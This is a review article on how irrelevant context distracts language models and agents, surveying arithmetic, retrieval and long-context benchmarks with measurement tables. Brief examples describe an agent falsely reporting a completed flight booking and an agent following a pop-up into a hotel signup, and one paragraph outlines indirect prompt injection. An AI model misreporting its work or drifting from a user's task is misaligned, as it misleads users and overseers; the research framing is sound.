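# Distraction by irrelevant context in language models and agents, and how well they recover

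## What counts as distraction, and what counts as recovery?

A language model bases its answers on the text and images in its input, some of which usually have nothing to do with the question. Distraction occurs when this irrelevant material, called a distractor, changes an answer or action it should not affect. Researchers have measured distraction in school arithmetic, in question answering over retrieved documents, and in agents, which are language models that operate software over many steps on a user's behalf.

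Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train ticket for Friday morning. Halfway through, the rail company's site shows a pop-up with a hotel discount. An agent that closes the pop-up and carries on with the form shows resistance, meaning it performs the same with the distractor as it would without it. Another agent clicks the offer and lands on a page of hotels. It may recover by going back, finding the Friday train and booking it, or it may sign the user up for the hotel scheme and stop without booking the train.

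Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalize a similar setting in *Caution for the Environment*, where nobody means any harm but the screen holds content unrelated to the user's goal. At each step they divide what the agent sees into useful and distracting content, and they label the possible actions accordingly. In their pop-up tests, the "gold" action is to press a button such as "No thanks" or the closing cross, and the "distracted" action is to do what the pop-up suggests. An action that the screen does not offer counts as invalid, which separates incompetence from distraction. On many real pages, clicking the main page also dismisses the pop-up, as *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) points out, so an agent may act correctly without pressing a button to close it.

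Ma and colleagues score one action on one screenshot. This measures resistance but cannot measure recovery, because the test ends where recovery would begin. Tests that run to the end of a task have a different weakness, because a success may mean either that the agent ignored the disturbance or that it went off course and recovered. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, let agents finish web and phone tasks with and without disturbances in the interface. To tell the two kinds of success apart, they also compare the paths. They count the steps that must be replaced, deleted or inserted to turn one run into the other, and divide by the length of the undisturbed run. Where both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, or about four edits for every five steps. Part of that is presumably ordinary variation, since agents seldom take the same path twice, but it shows how much runs with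 the same final score can differ.

An agent also hasn't recovered just because it says it has. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

### Tokens, context, loop and harness

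Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that one token is four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The ratio varies by model. Anthropic says a million tokens is about 750,000 words on older Claude models and about 555,000 on current ones.

The context is all the material a model processes when it answers, and the context window is the most it can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. Standing instructions, earlier messages, documents, images, tool results and the model's own output all count towards it. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens. Material generally stays in the context once it has entered, so the text of a pop-up from the third step of a booking may still be there at the thirtieth. It is removed only when the surrounding software deletes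 it or when compaction replaces the history with a summary.

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. An agent is a model in a loop. The model receives an observation, such as a screenshot, and chooses an action. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and then the model chooses again. The agent that clicked on the hotel offer therefore chooses its next action with a page of hotels in its context.

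The harness is the software around the model that runs this loop, supplies the tools and determines what stays in the context. Some developers use "harness" only for the code that runs the loop and call the instructions, tool descriptions and memory rules the "scaffold", while others use "harness" for everything except the model. The broader meaning suits the study of distraction, because changing the memory rules can alter an agent's behaviour just as changing the model can. An agent's score always reflects the model and harness together. Wu and colleagues tested two phone agents that ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and each completed 40% of tasks undisturbed. Under disturbance, one completed nine of 35 tasks (25.7%) and the other completed three (8.6%), though the sample is too small for a firm ranking.

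### Five kinds of distractor

Random text has no connection with the task. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", which lowered the model's internal score for "Berlin". Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added whole unrelated documents or someone else's chat history to questions from eleven existing tests.

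Hard negatives resemble the question or the evidence but don't help answer the question. Saturday's timetable would be one for the ticket agent. Lee and colleagues had a language model write a hard negative for each test question, then filtered out cases where the added text unintentionally helped.

There is no sharp line between random text and hard negatives, and an early paper by Shi, Chen and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), covers both. They inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of a set of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, the question is how old Jessica is, and the added sentence is about the age of another girl's father. Some other sentences give a person's shoe size. How much wording a sentence shared with the problem affected how much harm it did.

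Instruction-like residue is text in a document that reads like an order but wasn't addressed to the model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an "Output as JSON" left behind by some interface and an editor's note to revise a paragraph. A model asked to translate the document should translate the note along with the rest, and it has been distracted if it follows the note instead.

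Interface events are things that happen on the screen during a task, such as pop-ups, cookie banners, autoplaying videos and incoming calls. Wu and colleagues built 42 types of disturbance, but some are not distractors in the strict sense. Tiny fonts and cramped lines make a page harder to read but give the agent nothing to follow, so the study's overall scores combine the effects of distraction and difficulty reading the screen.

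An agent's own earlier output can also distract it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Although each total depends on the one before, an update was scored as correct if the model added the new value properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors should not have lowered accuracy. Recovering from a distraction can therefore also require resisting one, since an agent that has followed a pop-up has a record of doing so in its context.

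Some material that looks irrelevant belongs in none of these groups. "The capital of Germany is Munich" is conflicting evidence, because it bears directly on the question and is false. In an example from Kukreja and colleagues, "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score for "Berlin" even though it is not evidence for that answer, apparently because it showed the model what sort of answer to give.

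### Sheer length and deliberate attack

Accuracy tends to fall as the context grows, even when there is nothing wrong with the content. Anthropic's documentation calls this context rot. An experiment that adds ten pages of unrelated text therefore tests the effects of both length and content. Sinha and colleagues could separate the two because they controlled whether the history contained errors. Any accuracy the models lost between the first and hundredth turns with an error-free history came from length, and the further loss when the history contained errors came from content. Shi and colleagues added a single sentence, so length can hardly explain their results. Lee and colleagues used whole documents and chat histories, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

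Attacks differ from distraction in intent. In indirect prompt injection, the best-known form of attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will later read. Su and colleagues note that their leftover phrases work in much the same way without an attacker, and a model may be unable to tell the two apart. An attacker can search for the wording that works best, so the success rate of attacks gives some indication of the worst case, while a distraction score measures how a model handles irrelevant material that nobody planted.

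### Points and percentages

Two measures of a distractor's effect are common. The absolute drop is the score without distractors minus the score with them, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the score without distractors. A model that falls from 80 to 72 loses 8 points, or 10%, and one that falls from 40 to 34 loses 6 points, or 15%. The first model has the larger absolute drop but the smaller relative drop. The same reversal appears in Wu and colleagues' results for web agents and in Lee and colleagues' results for models facing hard negatives.

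| System | Source | Without distractors | With distractors | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Wu and colleagues | 85.6 | 71.4 | 14.2 points | 17% |
| WebVoyager | Wu and colleagues | 31.3 | 17.9 | 13.4 points | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lee and colleagues | 77.8 | 48.0 | 29.8 points | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Lee and colleagues | 32.4 | 6.3 | 26.1 points | 81% |

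The absolute drop is how many more tasks in a hundred will fail. The relative drop is the loss as a share of the system's original score. It is the fairer way to compare a weak system with a strong one, because a system that scores 10 has only 10 points to lose, but it becomes erratic when scores are low. Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, but that figure (81%) comes from a small DeepSeek model, and much of it comes from how they average scores. They use the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down, and this model scored 0.8 on one of the eleven tests. The ordinary mean of the same scores falls by about 45%.

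In 2023, Shi and colleagues used a relative measure called normalized accuracy, which is the score with distractors divided by the score without them, so 0.9 means a relative drop of 10%. They also used a stricter measure, in which a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every version of it, whichever irrelevant sentence is included. A model can therefore score badly on this measure even if it does well on average.

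The choice of measure matters most for comparisons over time. If distraction lowers an old model's score from 40 to 34 and its successor's from 80 to 74, both lose 6 points, but the relative drop halves from 15% to 7.5%. Robustness has then improved by the relative measure but not by the absolute one.

### Size and generation

"Bigger models" and "newer models" are easily confused. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and researchers usually study its effect within one family. Su and colleagues, for instance, tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. A generation is a step in a developer's series of releases. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came out one after another, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable 5 as the start of a fifth model generation. By contrast, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and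 Sonnet 5.5 as current choices for different workloads, so comparing them doesn't measure progress over time.

A new generation of models usually brings new training data and methods along with any change in size, and agents often get a new harness too. Comparing generations can therefore give a different result from comparing sizes within one generation. Su and colleagues found that, without a thinking stage, larger Qwen3 models resisted residue less well than small ones. This doesn't show whether the next generation of Qwen will do better or worse at any given size.

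The trend in distraction across model generations is evidence of how long AI agents are likely to remain incoherent, meaning prone to drift from the task a user gave them. On one view, distraction is a shortfall in ability that shrinks as models improve. On another, some of it will persist, or grow with the difficulty of the task, however capable models become.

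## How much does irrelevant text derail reasoning?

Irrelevant text can leave a model's score almost unchanged or eliminate most of it. The effect depends mainly on the text's content, though the drop can look larger or smaller depending on how researchers measure it. The earliest measurements used school arithmetic problems, where it is easy to check that a sentence is irrelevant to the answer.

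### School arithmetic, 2023 to 2025

The scores that Shi and colleagues reported in 2023 are out of date because the models they tested are obsolete, but later benchmarks followed their design. Their benchmark, GSM-IC, starts from 100 school math word problems that take two to seven steps to solve. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age, which is 24. The benchmark adds the irrelevant sentence that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Shi and colleagues varied the added sentence's topic, the person it mentions and the size of its number to produce 58,052 versions of the problems, and they tested models on a sample of 4,000.

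OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted with a worked example that spells out its steps, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was about something else (80.7%). Mentioning a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem also lowered accuracy more than mentioning a stranger. The size of the number in the added sentence mattered less.

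The errors varied. In another problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, and the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. The correct cost of Maria's soap for a year is $48. With one style of prompt, the model used the ten months in its calculation and answered $960. With another, it ignored the ten months but didn't account for each bar lasting two months, and answered $96.

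The design exaggerates the effect somewhat. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, which inflates the score without distractors. The same method solved about 60% of a set they had not filtered this way, so accuracy would probably have fallen after any change of wording. They also report that the model solved every version of only 6% of the problems, but the sample contains about 40 versions of each problem. A model with a 3% chance of error on each version would get all 40 right only about 30% of the time. The gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences is stronger evidence, because both kinds were added to the same problems.

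Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple went further in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Their GSM-NoOp problems include an irrelevant clause that looks as if it calls for a calculation. In one, reproduced in pnote.eu's *How do you check if an LLM is good at math?*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but a model that subtracts the small ones answers 185. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0% on problems like this. Meta's Llama 3 8B fell from 76% to 19%. Mirzadeh and colleagues report a largest drop of 65%, which must mean percentage points, because Llama's 57-point fall is a relative drop of 75%.

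Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp problems, so later researchers have had to write their own. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) compares seemingly relevant clauses modeled on GSM-NoOp with filler clauses that contain the same number but give no reason to use it. The filler lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when models answered directly, about two-thirds as much as the seemingly relevant clauses did, and by 5.2 points when models wrote out their steps, about half as much. Filler with no digits had no measurable effect, so an irrelevant number does some harm by itself and more when the wording suggests a use for it.

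Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, consists of computer-generated problems about quantities that depend on one another. For example, the solver is told that the Arts Campus has three supermarkets from one chain and that the Science Park has one more than that from another chain, and must work out how many the Science Park has. The distractors are sentences of the same form about other shops. The solver can't tell that they are irrelevant without working out which quantities the answer depends on, so GSM-DC tests the ability to find relevant information as well as to ignore the rest.

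On five-step problems in GSM-DC, xAI's Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% of the time with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. One wrong equation fails the whole solution under this scoring, and accuracy on final answers fell less. One reason may be that GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after dividing by five, so there are just five possible answers and a lucky guess is fairly likely.

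Yang and colleagues also conclude that distractors cause more errors in longer problems. They model the error rate as proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, so errors rise faster when δ is larger. For Grok-3-Beta they report a δ of 0.11 in two-step problems and 0.49 in five-step problems. The second figure doesn't fit the scores above. With a δ of 0.49, fifteen distractors would cause nearly four times as many errors as one, but the share of failed solutions rose only from 57% to 81%. The conclusion may still be right, but these exponents are not a reliable measure of how much more distractors affect longer problems.

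### NoisyBench

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues tested distraction by whole documents rather than single sentences. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes 2,766 questions from eleven existing tests. Three of these measure question answering from retrieved documents, three measure mathematical, scientific or logical reasoning, and three measure alignment, for example whether a model's answers show social bias. In the other two, the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline.

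Each question is asked in four conditions: alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard negative. On all but one test, most distractors exceed 12,000 tokens. The retrieval tests already included hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the other tests. In one airline task, the customer wants the cheapest suitable flight from New York to Seattle. The hard negative is a rambling account of the customer's frequent-flyer status and a free-baggage offer that may not apply.

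The table gives the harmonic-mean scores for all seven models. The last column shows the drop with hard negatives, calculated with the ordinary mean of the same eleven scores instead.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives | Relative drop, hard negatives | Same drop, ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38% | 29% |
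| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 35% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 44% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 81% | 45% |

Hard negatives lowered every model's scores more than any other kind of distractor, and length alone doesn't explain the drop. When Lee and colleagues mixed several kinds of distractor and held the total length constant, scores fell further than with any single kind, and they fell most when the mixture included hard negatives. Accuracy also fell as the distractor became more similar to the question.

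Losses varied widely between tests. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points each on two of the retrieval tests and the shop's customer-service test. It lost 35 points on a set of logic puzzles and 33.5 on BBQ, the test of social bias. These five tests account for 86% of its total loss. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, it lost only 4.5 points. The AIME distractors were much shorter than the others, which may have limited the loss, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost almost 35 points on the same problems.

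Lee and colleagues also let models use tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools raised scores when the input was clean, but with any of the three kinds of distractor, models did worse with tools than without them.

### What lies behind "up to 80%"

Lee and colleagues' headline figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a much larger one, and owes much of its size to the harmonic mean. That is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

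harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Scores of 80 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 40.5 but a harmonic mean of about 2, because a score near zero has a large reciprocal. The small DeepSeek model's score of 0.8 comes from the shop's customer-service test, where it scored 10.2 without distractors. If that test is excluded, distractors lower the model's harmonic mean from 41.5 to 20.3, a drop of 51% rather than 81%. The same test inflates the drop that Lee and colleagues report for this model with random documents, which is 64% by the harmonic mean and 25% by the ordinary mean.

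The customer-service tests are also scored unusually strictly, with a task counting only if the agent succeeds on every one of several attempts. If four successes are required and all tasks are equally hard, an agent's score would fall from about 75 to 25 when its success rate per attempt falls from 93% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by close to that much in the shop. Some other tests count a task as solved if any one of several attempts is correct, which hides distraction that makes a model less reliable without making it fail every time.

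Some of the hard negatives may have misled the models instead of distracting them. In one BBQ example, two parents at a school, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar, refuse to sign a permission slip, and the question is who strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. With a hard negative in the context, a model answered "Noor", citing in its written reasoning an added story in which Noor listens to a man called Omar at home and accepts his view. That story is relevant to the question, even if it doesn't settle it, so the model relied on weak evidence, not irrelevant text. Lee and colleagues' filtering evidently let some borderline cases through.

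The paper concludes that random text alone can make models misaligned, citing drops on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. But both drops come from the hard-negative condition. Random text caused smaller drops, to 90.0 for Gemini and 87.0 for DeepSeek with random documents, and to 84.0 and 85.0 with random chat.

The effect is still substantial after these corrections. By the ordinary mean, the seven models lost 21% to 45% of their scores with hard negatives and 8% to 25% with random documents. All seven models date from 2025, so these figures don't describe the models of late 2026.

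### A steady average with unsteady answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested newer models with meaningless text. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words, each a random string of three to eight letters, and excluded any that resembled common English words. From these they built ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and placed them in a separate message before the question. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions meant to be very hard) and SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers).

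Across the four tests, the average accuracy of GPT-5.5, the strongest model, changed by at most 0.9 points. Its accuracy on individual questions changed much more, but some questions became harder and others easier, so the changes largely cancelled out.

When asked which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, GPT-5.4 correctly answered Liverpool without the pseudo-words but answered Napoli with them. In another example, it had to pick the vowel that lacks a vertical axis of symmetry from options that included consonants. It chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without the pseudo-words, and correctly chose E with them.

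Zhang and colleagues measure such changes by asking each question many times. They put it to the model 20 times on its own and twice with each of the ten contexts, which makes 20 attempts either way. The change for question i is then

Δᵢ = accuracy on question i with irrelevant text − accuracy on question i without it

Averaging Δᵢ over all N questions gives the usual change in score, in which gains and losses cancel. Instability is the average after removing the minus signs:

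instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Worst-tail degradation looks only at the questions that suffered most. Zhang and colleagues rank the questions from the largest loss to the largest gain, take the worst 10%, and average their losses. If m is the number of questions in that tenth,

worst-tail degradation = −(sum of the m lowest values of Δᵢ) / m

Suppose a test has ten questions. With irrelevant text, accuracy rises by 50 points on one question, falls by 50 points on another and stays the same on the other eight. The mean change is 0, so the model looks perfectly robust. Instability, the mean absolute change, is (50 + 50) / 10 = 10 points. The worst tenth is a single question, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

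Both measures would be above zero even if the irrelevant text had no effect, because a model's answers vary between attempts. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 points on average by chance. Looking only at the worst tenth of questions increases the effect of chance, since it tends to select questions where chance happened to lower the score most. To estimate this effect, Zhang and colleagues simulate experiments in which both batches come from the attempts without irrelevant text. They average the results of 1,000 simulations and subtract that average from the observed values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this reduces instability from 4.6 to 2.4 points and worst-tail degradation from 20.6 to 10.0, so chance accounted for about half of each.

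The correction is rough and can remove too much. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b has a corrected instability of 1.2 points but a mean change of 2.1 points, even though the true average size of the changes can't be smaller than the average change. Zhang and colleagues therefore also check worst-tail degradation by using half of the attempts to find the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. By this method, GPT-5.5 loses 12.0 points on its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 18.4), so its losses there are not just due to chance.

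The table shows each model's largest value for each measure across the four tests, in percentage points. The figures for instability and worst-tail degradation are the corrected ones.

| Model | Largest change in mean accuracy | Highest instability | Highest worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
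| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Mistral Large 3 is an extreme case. Its accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA-Diamond questions, but its overall score on that test fell by only 3.0. Some other models' overall scores changed more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond from text that contained no information. A small drop can also be misleading when a model rarely answers correctly. GPT-4.1 looks very stable on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answers only 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with, so its accuracy can't fall much.

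The affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because the changes were fairly repeatable within a model. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's attempts into two halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average. A developer therefore can't use a list of one model's fragile questions to protect another model. Questions on which a model was already unsure tended to change more, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether its answers would get better or worse.

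Pseudo-words are artificial, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, random web pages, and a chat history in which the model answers 20 other questions from the same test. All of them caused instability, and the chat history caused the most. Pseudo-words caused the largest losses of the four on MMLU-Pro but the smallest on SimpleQA. The different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

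Even a few pseudo-words (ten tokens) changed some answers. For GPT-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also affected which questions suffered. GPT-5.4's changes at 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens but at only 0.08 with those at 10,000. Testing with short irrelevant text therefore does little to predict which answers will change in a long context.

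### Why the two 2026 studies seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues found that irrelevant text sharply lowers scores, while Zhang and colleagues found that it barely changes them. Most of the disagreement comes from the kind of distractor. Zhang and colleagues used no hard negatives, and in Lee and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% with hard negatives but only 9% with random documents.

Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond. The model lost 2.1 points with Zhang and colleagues' pseudo-words, 2.9 points with Lee and colleagues' random documents, and 5.0 points with hard negatives. The two studies roughly agree on the effect of unrelated text, though the comparison is inexact because Lee and colleagues set reasoning effort to high and Zhang and colleagues kept it as low as possible.

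GPT-4.1's average score changed by at most 0.9 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but on GSM-DC's arithmetic problems its score fell from 26% to 2% as the number of distractors increased. This comparison is loose because the tasks differ as well as the distractors. But a model can easily ignore gibberish and still fail to pick out three useful sentences from a dozen that look alike.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, report that ready-made distractors have a limited effect on contemporary models. But when they used an automated search to find distractors suited to each model, performance fell by more than 45% on average. This search is close to an attack, so the figure is nearer to a worst case than to everyday use. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that red herrings in a graduate economics exam lowered the accuracy of 38 models, and that models that reason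 by default were among both the most and the least affected.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of models. Only gpt-oss-120b appears in both studies, and Lee and colleagues included small models that lost far more than the large ones. Zhang and colleagues' results also vary widely between models, so a study of Mistral Large 3 alone would have been much less reassuring than a study of GPT-5.5 alone.

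The choice of measure explains why Zhang and colleagues can report both a robust average and unreliable answers, since the average can stay steady while results on individual questions change a lot. It can't explain away the losses in NoisyBench, because a large fall in the average always means large changes on individual questions. The average is enough to predict how many of a thousand questions a model will get right, but not whether one particular answer will be reliable.

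The studies also agree that unrelated conversation can be more disruptive than unrelated prose. Question-and-answer histories caused the most instability in GPT-5.4, and random chats hurt four of Lee and colleagues' seven models, including both Gemini models, more than random documents did. Random chat lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12.3 points, more than twice as much as hard negatives did. Chat histories may interfere because their questions and answers have the same format as the task. But chats were also the longest distractors in NoisyBench, so some of the harm may have come from their length.

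## Does a long context hurt even when it contains everything needed?

A long context hurt most of the models tested, though the reasons vary and most of those models date from 2025 or earlier. A longer input usually makes the relevant passage harder to find and adds more distractors, some of which resemble it. Length alone may also hurt performance, even when the model can find the passage and there are no distractors. Researchers have designed experiments that change one of these factors at a time to separate their effects.

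### Where the passage is

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage while keeping the length and the distractors the same. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It scored 56.1% from memory with no passages, so it did slightly worse with the answer in the middle of 20 passages than with none.

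The answer's position explains only part of the loss. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when given only the answer passage. Adding 19 hard negatives lowered its score by 12.5 points even with the answer in the best position, and moving the answer to the worst position lowered it by another 22. Claude 1.3 scored 76.1% with the answer passage alone and between 55.9% and 60.1% with 20 passages, depending on the answer's position, so most of its loss came from the extra passages.

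Later tests didn't always show the same pattern. In *HELMET* (2024), which used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models tended to do best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) compared eleven positions in a simpler test and found no notable difference between them. Putting important material first is therefore not a reliable remedy.

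### Finding a passage that shares no words with the question

The standard test of long-context retrieval is the needle in a haystack, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks about it. According to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recent models have largely mastered it. But the question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the answer by matching words.

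Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, tested whether models can find a relevant sentence (the needle) in a long text when it shares little wording with the question. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. They tested 13 models whose developers claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the models scored less than half of what they had scored on texts of under 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o did better than most, but still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Models did much better at the same lengths when the question and the needle shared wording.

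Chroma objects that 72.4% of these questions need outside knowledge, such as where a museum is, so the test doesn't measure word matching alone. But the questions need the same knowledge when the text is short, so this can't explain why accuracy falls with length. Chroma also wrote its own needles that varied in similarity to the question, and accuracy fell faster with length when the similarity was low.

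In two small open models, added length lowered scores more when the relevant passage was harder to find. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports their scores on this test and on a question-answering test from the RULER suite. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on this test but only from 85.2% to 75.4% on the RULER test. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on this test and from 86.4% to 77.0% on the RULER test. The added length was the same in both tests, so length alone can't account for the larger falls.

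### More hard negatives at the same length

Chroma sells a database for finding relevant documents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long, unfiltered contexts cause problems. Its experiments are still useful because they vary the distractors while holding the length constant. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 models.

In one test, the needle says that the best writing tip the author got from a college classmate was to write every week. The hard negatives include the best tip from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, and advice from the classmate that the author no longer thinks is the best. Chroma measured accuracy at several context lengths with no hard negatives, with one, and with all four. One lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with length. Some hard negatives lowered accuracy much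 more than others.

When they failed, Claude models often answered that they couldn't find the information, while GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong answer taken from a hard negative. Both count as errors, but the second is harder for a user to notice. The evidence is narrow, since Chroma used only two questions for this test, with four hard negatives each.

The order of the haystack's sentences also mattered. All 18 models did better on average when Chroma shuffled them, which left the length and topic unchanged. Chroma doesn't know why coherent text is harder to search than shuffled text.

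Chroma also measured how much a long context hurts performance overall in a more realistic setting. It asked models 306 questions about chat histories averaging about 113,000 tokens, then asked them again with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the chat history didn't include the dates.

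### Length by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They split each problem into the question and all the evidence needed to solve it, placed the evidence first, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The problems came from existing tests of school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). They also added a simple task, summing three numbers from a list of 50.

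They used four arrangements:

- **Essays:** essays by the investor Paul Graham separate the evidence from the question.
- **Spaces between:** blank spaces replace the essays.
- **Masked:** the filler keeps its place, but the model can't read it. The evidence stays as far from the question as before.
- **Spaces before:** the spaces come first, and the evidence and question stay side by side.

The table shows the loss in percentage points at 30,000 tokens of filler. The starting scores are from the essay experiment and differ slightly in the other experiments.

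| Model | Task | Score without filler | Essays | Spaces between | Masked | Spaces before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adding numbers | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exams | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Adding numbers | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
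| Mistral-7B | Arithmetic | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Exams | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Programming | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

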